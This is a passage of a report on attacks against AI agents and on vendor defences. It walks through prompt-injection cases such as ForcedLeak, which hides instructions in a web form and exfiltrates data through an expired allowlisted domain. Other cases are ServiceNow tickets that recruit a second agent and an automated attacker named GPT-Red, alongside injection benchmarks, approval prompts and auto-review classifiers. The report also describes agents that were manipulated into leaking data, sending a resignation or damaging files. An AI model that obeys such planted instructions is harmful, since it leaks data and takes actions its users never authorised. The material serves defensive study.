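In September 2026 the security company Noma described an attack on workflow agents that does not require deceiving them. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives an example in which an outsider emails a company's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's latest email. The workflow finds the information and replies, because it has access that the outsider lacks. Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma, told IT Brew that the workflow does not detect that an attacker, rather than its developer, is running it. Noma found the problem in Google Workflows and says Google has confirmed a fix.

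Levi advises companies to have the workflow check the sender's domain first and drop outside mail. That would make a customer support inbox useless, and it would not stop a junior employee from asking the same question. His other suggestion, a separate authorization check between the model's output and any sensitive action, covers both cases.

Levi's *GitLost* describes a related exposure in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. The outcome resembles the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, but that attack required a user to ask Claude to look at the issues, whereas here the new issue itself started the agent.

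### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a public web form into sales leads in the customer database. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's account on a security forum.

The attacker first fills in the form, putting the instructions in the description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. The fields for names, company and email address accept only 40 to 80, too few for a set of instructions. Salesforce stores the text with the rest of the lead. The instructions take effect only when an employee asks Agentforce to process the lead, so they can remain in the database for weeks beforehand.

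In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the questions in it and draft a reply. With this ordinary request, the employee also invited the agent to act on whatever the lead contained. The planted questions included one about the email addresses of the other leads in the database and one about what colour red and yellow make. Noma had already used the colour question to confirm that Agentforce would answer requests unrelated to sales.

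The last instruction told the agent to include an image whose URL contained the email addresses. Salesforce's content security policy limited which domains the page could load images from, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. But one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and the researchers bought it for five dollars. The request for the image then sent the email addresses to a server they controlled.

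Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted Agentforce to sending output to approved addresses, but text that strangers enter in the form still reaches the model. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and quotes Itay Ravia, who documented EchoLeak, as saying the flaw relies on a subset of the same techniques. Noma warned that attackers could also alter customer records, but it demonstrated only the theft of email addresses and reported no victims.

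Running the agent with the requester's rights would not have helped, because an employee who processes leads is normally allowed to read them.

### One ServiceNow agent recruits another

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents use the requester's rights unless an administrator configures them otherwise. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that an employee with few rights could still use the agents to read a restricted record.

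Costello created an account that could write support tickets but not read other people's. He wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into his, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself. An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it. The platform passed the copying to a second agent, which could create and change records. The restricted text appeared in Costello's ticket, where he could read it, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

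ServiceNow calls this feature agent discovery, and three default settings made it possible. The standard models supported discovery, and the platform put agents published to the same channel into one team and marked each as available to the others. In further tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

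The attack does not meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. The administrator started the task and was allowed to read both tickets, and the condition does not consider the ticket's author, who gained from the attack. Siu and colleagues' separate requirement of data isolation does cover the attack, because it forbids the text of a restricted ticket from flowing into one that an unauthorised employee can read.

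ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agrees that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). Customers can prevent the attack by requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool, or by putting agents into separate teams so that an agent that reads strangers' text cannot call one that changes records. But the attack worked with agent discovery in its default state, and Costello says that users often don't realise the platform has grouped their agents. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it gains from such warnings, but his test shows that an agent's authority includes the tools of every agent it can call.

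### Impersonation by email address

Costello also found a flaw that let someone without a ServiceNow account act as any user. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). He reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later.

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can exchange messages with outside programs such as Slack. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added channels that let outside agents reach them. A program had to present a secret to use these channels, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. A program that presented the secret then needed only an employee's email address, without a password or second factor, to be treated as that employee.

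Costello thought these two errors alone posed a fairly small risk. An attacker could send the support staff a message in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account, but could not see the reply. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. An internal part of the platform could start any active agent, including one that the customer had never deployed to a channel. One of the sample agents that ServiceNow supplied could create records in any table.

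Posing as an administrator, Costello told this agent to create a user account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. He could not see these questions, so he waited several seconds each time and then told it to proceed. He then reset the new account's password and signed in with full control of the platform. The confirmation step offered no protection because the platform let Costello, still posing as the administrator, approve his own requests.

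MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record published on 12 January, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In the same record, CISA judges that attackers could automate the attack and reports no exploitation. ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the sample agent. Costello warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents, and he recommends a second authentication factor whenever a channel links an outside identity to an employee's account.

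### Deceived models and failed checks

In BodySnatcher, Costello sent his instructions through the channel meant for users, under a name that the platform had accepted. This was not a prompt injection, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would still have obeyed him. In his ticket attack, by contrast, every identity was genuine, but the model followed text from someone who had no right to direct it.

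Workflow identity hijacking differs from both because the failure is in authorization, the check on what a requester, known or unknown, is allowed to have. The sender does not pretend to be anyone else, and the model understands the request correctly. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust said in Security Magazine that Noma's attack was not simply prompt injection.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Cases | What would prevent it |
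|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model obeys text from someone who may not instruct it | ForcedLeak, the ServiceNow tickets | Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools |
| Authentication | The platform accepts a false identity | CVE-2025-12420 | A separate secret for each customer and a second factor |
| Authorization | The platform does not check what the requester may have | Workflow identity hijacking, the salary database | Comparing the requester's rights with the data before replying |

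Authentication failures are older than AI agents and have established remedies, but they still appear in new agent products. *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*, by 0xn3va, describes one in a tool for building agents. An attacker could overwrite the identity under which an agent ran, partly because the agent did not verify a token's signature. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

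A company that treats all three failures as prompt injection may buy a filter that has no effect on two of them. Official records do not always make the distinction clear. MITRE's record lists CVE-2025-12420 under execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the sample agent's excessive privileges better than the shared secret that let the attacker in.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without going through the agent. In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to customers' Salesforce accounts and other services. They also took refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again.

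*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in companies' Salesforce databases. They then exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to collect such credentials, which could give access to other systems.

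Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers took tokens from the supplier that held them, so they could use the same method against every customer. Prompt injection would have required them to get text in front of each company's agent. Salesforce's own software had no flaw in this case.

The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The scope of each grant limited the damage, because the attackers could reach only accounts that someone had set up to work with Drift, not others in the same company. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, for any service, as compromised.

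The attackers did not have to deceive Drift's model, and the stolen tokens would have been just as useful if Drift had been a conventional program. The theft matters for agents because each new workflow agent adds stored grants, which remain valid even when the agent is idle.

### Agents that nobody uses

Arrakis Security, which sells security products for AI agents, examined thousands of its customers' agents over twelve weeks in 2026. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, said that in most companies nobody owns an agent, so nobody removes its access when people stop using it.

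Some of these agents may run only once a quarter. Companies are more likely to have abandoned the 44 percent that had not run in 180 days, though some of those may run only once a year.

Dormant agents are a greater risk when outsiders can start them. About a quarter of the dormant agents accepted unsigned requests from outside the company through a webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a message. Given the share of agents that were dormant, this implies that roughly 19 percent of all agents examined were both dormant and open to outsiders in this way. In total, 22.9 percent of all agents had at least one unsecured trigger, including those with other weaknesses, such as accepting the same request twice.

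The configurations of 19 percent of the agents contained keys or tokens that never expired. Someone who copies one can use it until the company revokes it, even if the company deletes the agent.

Arrakis also found agents that could pass a task to a second agent, which had its own credentials. The first agent receives the answer but not the permissions, so a list of its own permissions would not show everything it can obtain. The salary database example had the same problem, but here the requester is an agent.

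These figures come from Arrakis, which profits when they look alarming, and its customers may not be typical. It also defines some categories broadly. It reports that 70 percent of agents were connected to a sensitive service, but it counts marketing platforms as sensitive. The figures measure exposure and do not show how many agents attackers had used.

Costello's work still gives a reason to take dormant agents seriously, because the agent in BodySnatcher had to be active but didn't have to be in use. ServiceNow marks agents as dormant after 90 days without use, and Costello advises administrators to review dormant agents and switch off or delete any they no longer need.

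### What the logs leave out

When an agent acts under a person's name, the log records the person and the action but not whether the person or the agent chose it. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's Amazon cloud environment and used the engineer's signed-in credentials to get them. A log that identifies only the credentials' owner would attribute these requests to the engineer. The article promotes a product from the security company HYPR, but the problem does not depend on that product.

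The information missing from the log depends on whose rights the agent uses. If it uses the requester's rights, someone who made a harmless request can appear responsible for what the agent did. In Costello's ticket attack, an entry based on the user's identity would list the administrator, who had only asked for a ticket to be sorted. An agent that uses its builder's rights may be logged under an employee who was on holiday or has left the company.

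A service account separates the agent's actions from those of the staff. This helped after the Drift theft, because Larsen and colleagues could tell companies to search their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection user. The attackers had deleted records of their query jobs, but the logs survived. But if forty employees share an agent and the log records only the agent's account, it doesn't show which of them asked for salary data.

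To reconstruct a decision, investigators need to know which text the agent followed and who wrote it. Siu and colleagues separate these into instruction attribution and source attribution. Software can record the source of each text when it enters the agent's context. Finding out which text caused an action is much harder, because the cause has to be inferred from the model's internal processing, and no perfect method exists. A detailed log could show that the agent read Costello's ticket before it copied the restricted one, but it could not prove that Costello's ticket caused the copying.

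This uncertainty makes it hard to clear an innocent employee and lets a dishonest one blame the agent for their own actions. It also weakens automatic monitoring, because a baseline of an employee's normal behaviour is less useful once it includes an agent that reads hundreds of records at three in the morning. If the two share one credential, the company cannot cut off a compromised agent without also locking out the employee.

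## Training and filtering models against injected instructions, 2024 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far worked only if the model obeyed text from a stranger. If vendors could train models to ignore such text, or catch it before a model acted on it, an agent could keep its user's full authority with much less danger. The large AI companies adopted this approach early and have devoted a lot of computing power to it.

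OpenAI and Anthropic claim that a model can become resistant enough to prompt injection, not that it will stop every attack. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and wants to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, until a user can trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Anthropic hopes for agents that do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk". How much resistance is enough depends on who attacks the model, how often, and what the agent is allowed to do.

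### Training on attacks

Vendors can include attacks in the examples that teach a language model which instructions to follow. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed teaching models an instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the developer's over the user's, and the user's over any in a web page or a tool's output.

In adversarial training, a vendor looks for attacks that work against its current model, trains the model to resist them and then looks for new ones. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and shifts towards those that earn a reward. The company places injected instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to follow them, even when they sound official or urgent.

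Training that rewards a model for resisting injections must also reward it for completing the user's task, because a model that ignored every document would resist every injection but could not summarise an email.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Adversarial training needs far more attacks than people can write. In December 2025 OpenAI described a language model it had trained to attack the agent in Atlas. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

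Reinforcement learning suits training an automated attacker because a harmful task may take dozens of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning. In one demonstration, the attacker put an email containing injected instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released that version to all Atlas users.

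OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger successor, GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. By the end it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

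GPT-Red also worked outside its training scenarios, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

### Filters around the model

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that labels text as harmless or suspicious. In its browser extension, Anthropic uses a classifier to scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including images and deceptive buttons, and changes Claude's behaviour when the classifier detects an attack.

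In Anthropic's tests of November 2025, safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8 to 2.0 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for the newer Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The earlier safeguards had reduced Opus 4.5's rate only to 7.6 percent.

Filters have two weaknesses that more training data may not remove. An attacker can write instructions that look like normal business text, as the EchoLeak researchers did, and a stricter filter that catches more of these also flags more genuine mail. If an agent reads 1,000 harmless messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of them will raise about ten false alarms daily.

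Anthropic later added a second kind of filter, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, calls the combination auto mode. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently. If so, and if each missed 5 percent of attacks, 0.25 percent would pass both. But an attack that looks like part of the user's task might evade both for the same reason, which would raise the combined rate.

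### Benchmarks and adaptive attackers

The simplest test replays a fixed list of attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks with simulated tools, such as a mailbox and a bank account, and places injected instructions in the tools' output. Meta used it to test two guardrails, a classifier for incoming text and a second model that checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user. VentureBeat reports that the two together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 percent.

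WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents by Evtimov and colleagues, measures separately whether an agent starts to follow an injected instruction and whether it completes the attacker's goal. Attacks at least partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Part of the protection therefore came from the agents' lack of skill, and vendors are working to make them more capable.

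Tests that use a fixed list of attacks soon stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card, reports a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol against known attacks on connectors. The much older GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 0.998.

Real attackers can study a defence and design attacks for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way, including both training and filtering methods. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. This result is the main experimental reason to distrust a low attack success rate unless the attacker could adapt to the defence.

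### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded without mitigations. The table gives some of Anthropic's later results for its Opus models. The percentages have different units, and several come from different tests.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
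|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% of attempts; 81 scenarios | 0.5% of attempts in May; 0.08% and 1 scenario in July |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | None |
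| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |

VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card. The 200-attempt figures of 78.6 and 57.1 percent match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios for Opus 5. They are therefore probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, whereas 17.8 percent is the chance that a single attempt works.

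The fall from 23.6 to 1.4 percent reflects both better safeguards and a change of test. Sonnet 4, which was already available in August 2025, scored 13.8 percent without safeguards on the November test, so that test may have been easier. Opus 4.5's 1.4 percent and Opus 4.8's 31.5 percent are not comparable measures of how easy Claude is to attack, because only the first was measured with safeguards and the second came from a later test that used attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to improve it. The earlier Sonnet 4.6 had scored 50.7 percent on that later test, according to VentureBeat.

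Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same 129 scenarios in July, so the two can be compared directly. Without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 percent for Opus 5, so the model itself improved. The two figures for Opus 4.8 with safeguards probably differ because Anthropic tested different safeguards. Out of 1,290 attempts, 0.5 percent is about six successes and 0.08 percent is one.

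Newer models are not always more resistant to injected instructions. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 29.7 percent for Mythos 5 in the browser without safeguards, while VentureBeat reports 5.9 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5, at 0.93 percent, did better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse when operating a graphical interface, so a company cannot use a model's score in one setting to estimate its score in another.

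Whether the safeguards apply also depends on the product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, always runs with the probes, but developers who build agents on Anthropic's API get the model without them, according to VentureBeat, so the column without safeguards is the relevant one for those developers.

### What repeated attempts add

The earlier formula for over-shared files, 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts on an agent succeeds, where *p* is the chance of success for each attempt. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

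Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent.

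The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attacker has failed fifty times in one scenario, it is probably a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. The function 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* is concave in *p*, so by Jensen's inequality, when *p* varies between scenarios, the average chance of a break-in is lower than the chance calculated from the average *p*.

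The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple split in which the attacks never work in 37 percent of scenarios and each attempt in the other 63 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of success. The average success rate across all scenarios would then be 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 percent, for one attempt. It would rise to 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or 34 percent, after ten attempts and to 63 percent after a hundred. Three measurements cannot prove that this split is correct, and a better attacker might succeed in some of the scenarios where these attacks failed.

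Opus 5's results with a graphical interface show the same pattern in an extreme form. Attacks succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about nine scenarios.

Most users face less risk than the formula predicts, because repeated attempts gain the attacker little in scenarios where the defenses hold. But an attacker who finds the weak scenario can keep exploiting it, and a low average does not reveal it. Adding the probes did not fix this weakness.

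Opus 5 with auto mode resisted all 1,290 attempts in the browser, ten in each of 129 scenarios. If those attempts were independent, the true rate of successful attacks would very likely be below about 0.23 percent. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count each scenario as one trial. On that count, up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Both estimates assume that future attacks resemble those in the test.

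### Comparing vendors

Most published figures cannot be compared across companies. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for successful defences against known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic published a figure of 31.5 percent for successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser. Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 but published no absolute rate, according to VentureBeat.

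A shared test of resistance to injected instructions now exists. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that Gray Swan ran with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan's later benchmark uses attacks that people developed in such competitions to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

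Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. It warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because the attacks were developed partly on that model.

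OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark, also within 15 attempts. This is about four times Opus 5's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both reports, did worse on OpenAI's larger set, scoring 27.0 percent. Astra's figure was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's report, while Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but the size of the gap is unknown because the attacks differed and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards.

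The shared benchmark also gives an outside check on GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. GPT-Red had easily broken GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of GPT-Red's indirect injections after training on its attacks. But the two models were almost equally vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks, at 20.8 and 20.0 percent, so the training had not made Sol much harder for other attackers to deceive.

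The ranking of the three versions of GPT-5.6 depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports failure rates against OpenAI's indirect attacks of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant. On Gray Swan's test, Luna is the least resistant, at 43.9 percent, with Terra at 30.4. A customer who relies on a vendor's own attack tests can therefore choose the wrong model.

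Astra did better than Sol on both tests. It resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's indirect attacks, and its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was less than a third of Sol's. The later training therefore also improved resistance to attacks that GPT-Red had not written, though the remaining risk still looks very different on the two tests.

### Whether a model can be resistant enough

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but notes that it holds only with auto mode. A May 2026 paper takes the opposite view in its title, *AI agents may always fall for prompt injections*. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although it expects to keep reducing the risk.

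One theoretical argument for the pessimistic view builds on Siu and colleagues' point that wording alone does not make a request an attack. To recognize an attack, the model may need other facts that it never receives and that training cannot supply. For example, someone who has stolen a manager's email account may use it to ask for a file, and nothing in the text reveals the theft.

This argument rules out a guarantee but gives little indication of how often attacks succeed. In many of the attacks in this report, the model had enough information to refuse. It could have recognized that a Reddit comment should not request a one-time password, or that a newsletter page should not tell it to message everyone in a user's WhatsApp. The 2026 results show that vendors can train models to refuse far more of these requests, so training is useful even though it cannot provide a guarantee. The results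 do not refute the theory, because a test covers only a sample of attacks and cannot show that no successful attack exists.

The warning in *The Attacker Moves Second* also still stands, mainly because vendors have not fully tested it on their newest models. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker learned on older models before it attacked Opus 5. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender moved second. Anthropic had previously invited outsiders to attack what was then its newest model directly for a reward, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it released the system card.

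How well a model appears to resist injected instructions can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. OpenAI reports that human red-teamers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent. GPT-Red had the advantage of training against OpenAI's models, but the human result alone would still have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was.

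Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because attackers usually don't know how a victim has set up an agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone will notice. This is a good argument for an agent that a company builds privately, but it is weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own account without alerting the victim, as GPT-Red practised on a copy of the vending machine.

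In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, security researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a document and used them to steal confidential files from a folder that the user had connected. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with Opus 4.5, although two months earlier that model had shown Anthropic's lowest attack success rate in the browser. The stolen data left through Anthropic's own address, which the product trusted.

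Even a low attack success rate can matter, because one web page can reach many agents. On Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. If an attack with that success rate appeared on a page that 100,000 agents read, about 200 of them would follow it. A company might accept this rate for a signed-out agent that summarises news, but it could be far too high for an agent that can send payments from a business account.

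## Asking the user to approve actions

Because training and filters do not catch every injected instruction, many vendors also make the agent ask the user before it makes a purchase, sends a message or runs a command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator. The agent asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

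The best argument for asking users to approve actions is that they know what they asked for, while a filter can only estimate it. Anyone shown the resignation message in OpenAI's test of Atlas before it was sent would have rejected it, even without knowing about prompt injection. Asking for confirmation also works against new attacks and the model's own mistakes.

Asking users for approval does not necessarily slow them down. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. The experiment did not test resistance to attack.

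Approval protects the user only if the prompt describes the action accurately, the user pays attention to it, and nobody else can give the approval.

### What the prompt has to show

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit information the user needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the raw rows.

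Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
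| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is less certain, because the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests in the study were unsafe. A user who meets one dangerous request in a thousand has much less reason to look closely. The better prompts also take longer to read, and at 33 seconds each, a hundred would take 55 minutes.

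Some products reduce the number of decisions users have to make by asking them to approve a plan. The coding agent Devin does this and asks again before it submits its code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action. If an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the user can no longer prevent it.

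### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding assistant accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they consider some requests carefully.

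A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

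The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers might take more care with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts. But independent evidence also supports the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script but not what it would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one developer described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver.

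Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code's command-line users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Warnings work better when they interrupt the user and when the user can easily check the agent's result. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. With a fixed notice, 8.6 percent noticed something wrong, compared with 25 percent when alerts interrupted their work. The alerts raised detection from 6.3 to 40 percent in a cover letter task, where participants could easily check the result, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent in an email task. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because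 they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

### Automatic review in place of prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic now let software answer many of the approval prompts in their coding tools. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a second agent in Codex that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Previously, it would have asked 720 times. The user still has to approve access to each application that Codex operates on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

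Anthropic released a preview of its auto mode in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. An attacker's text therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a compromised agent cannot use explanations to get its actions approved.

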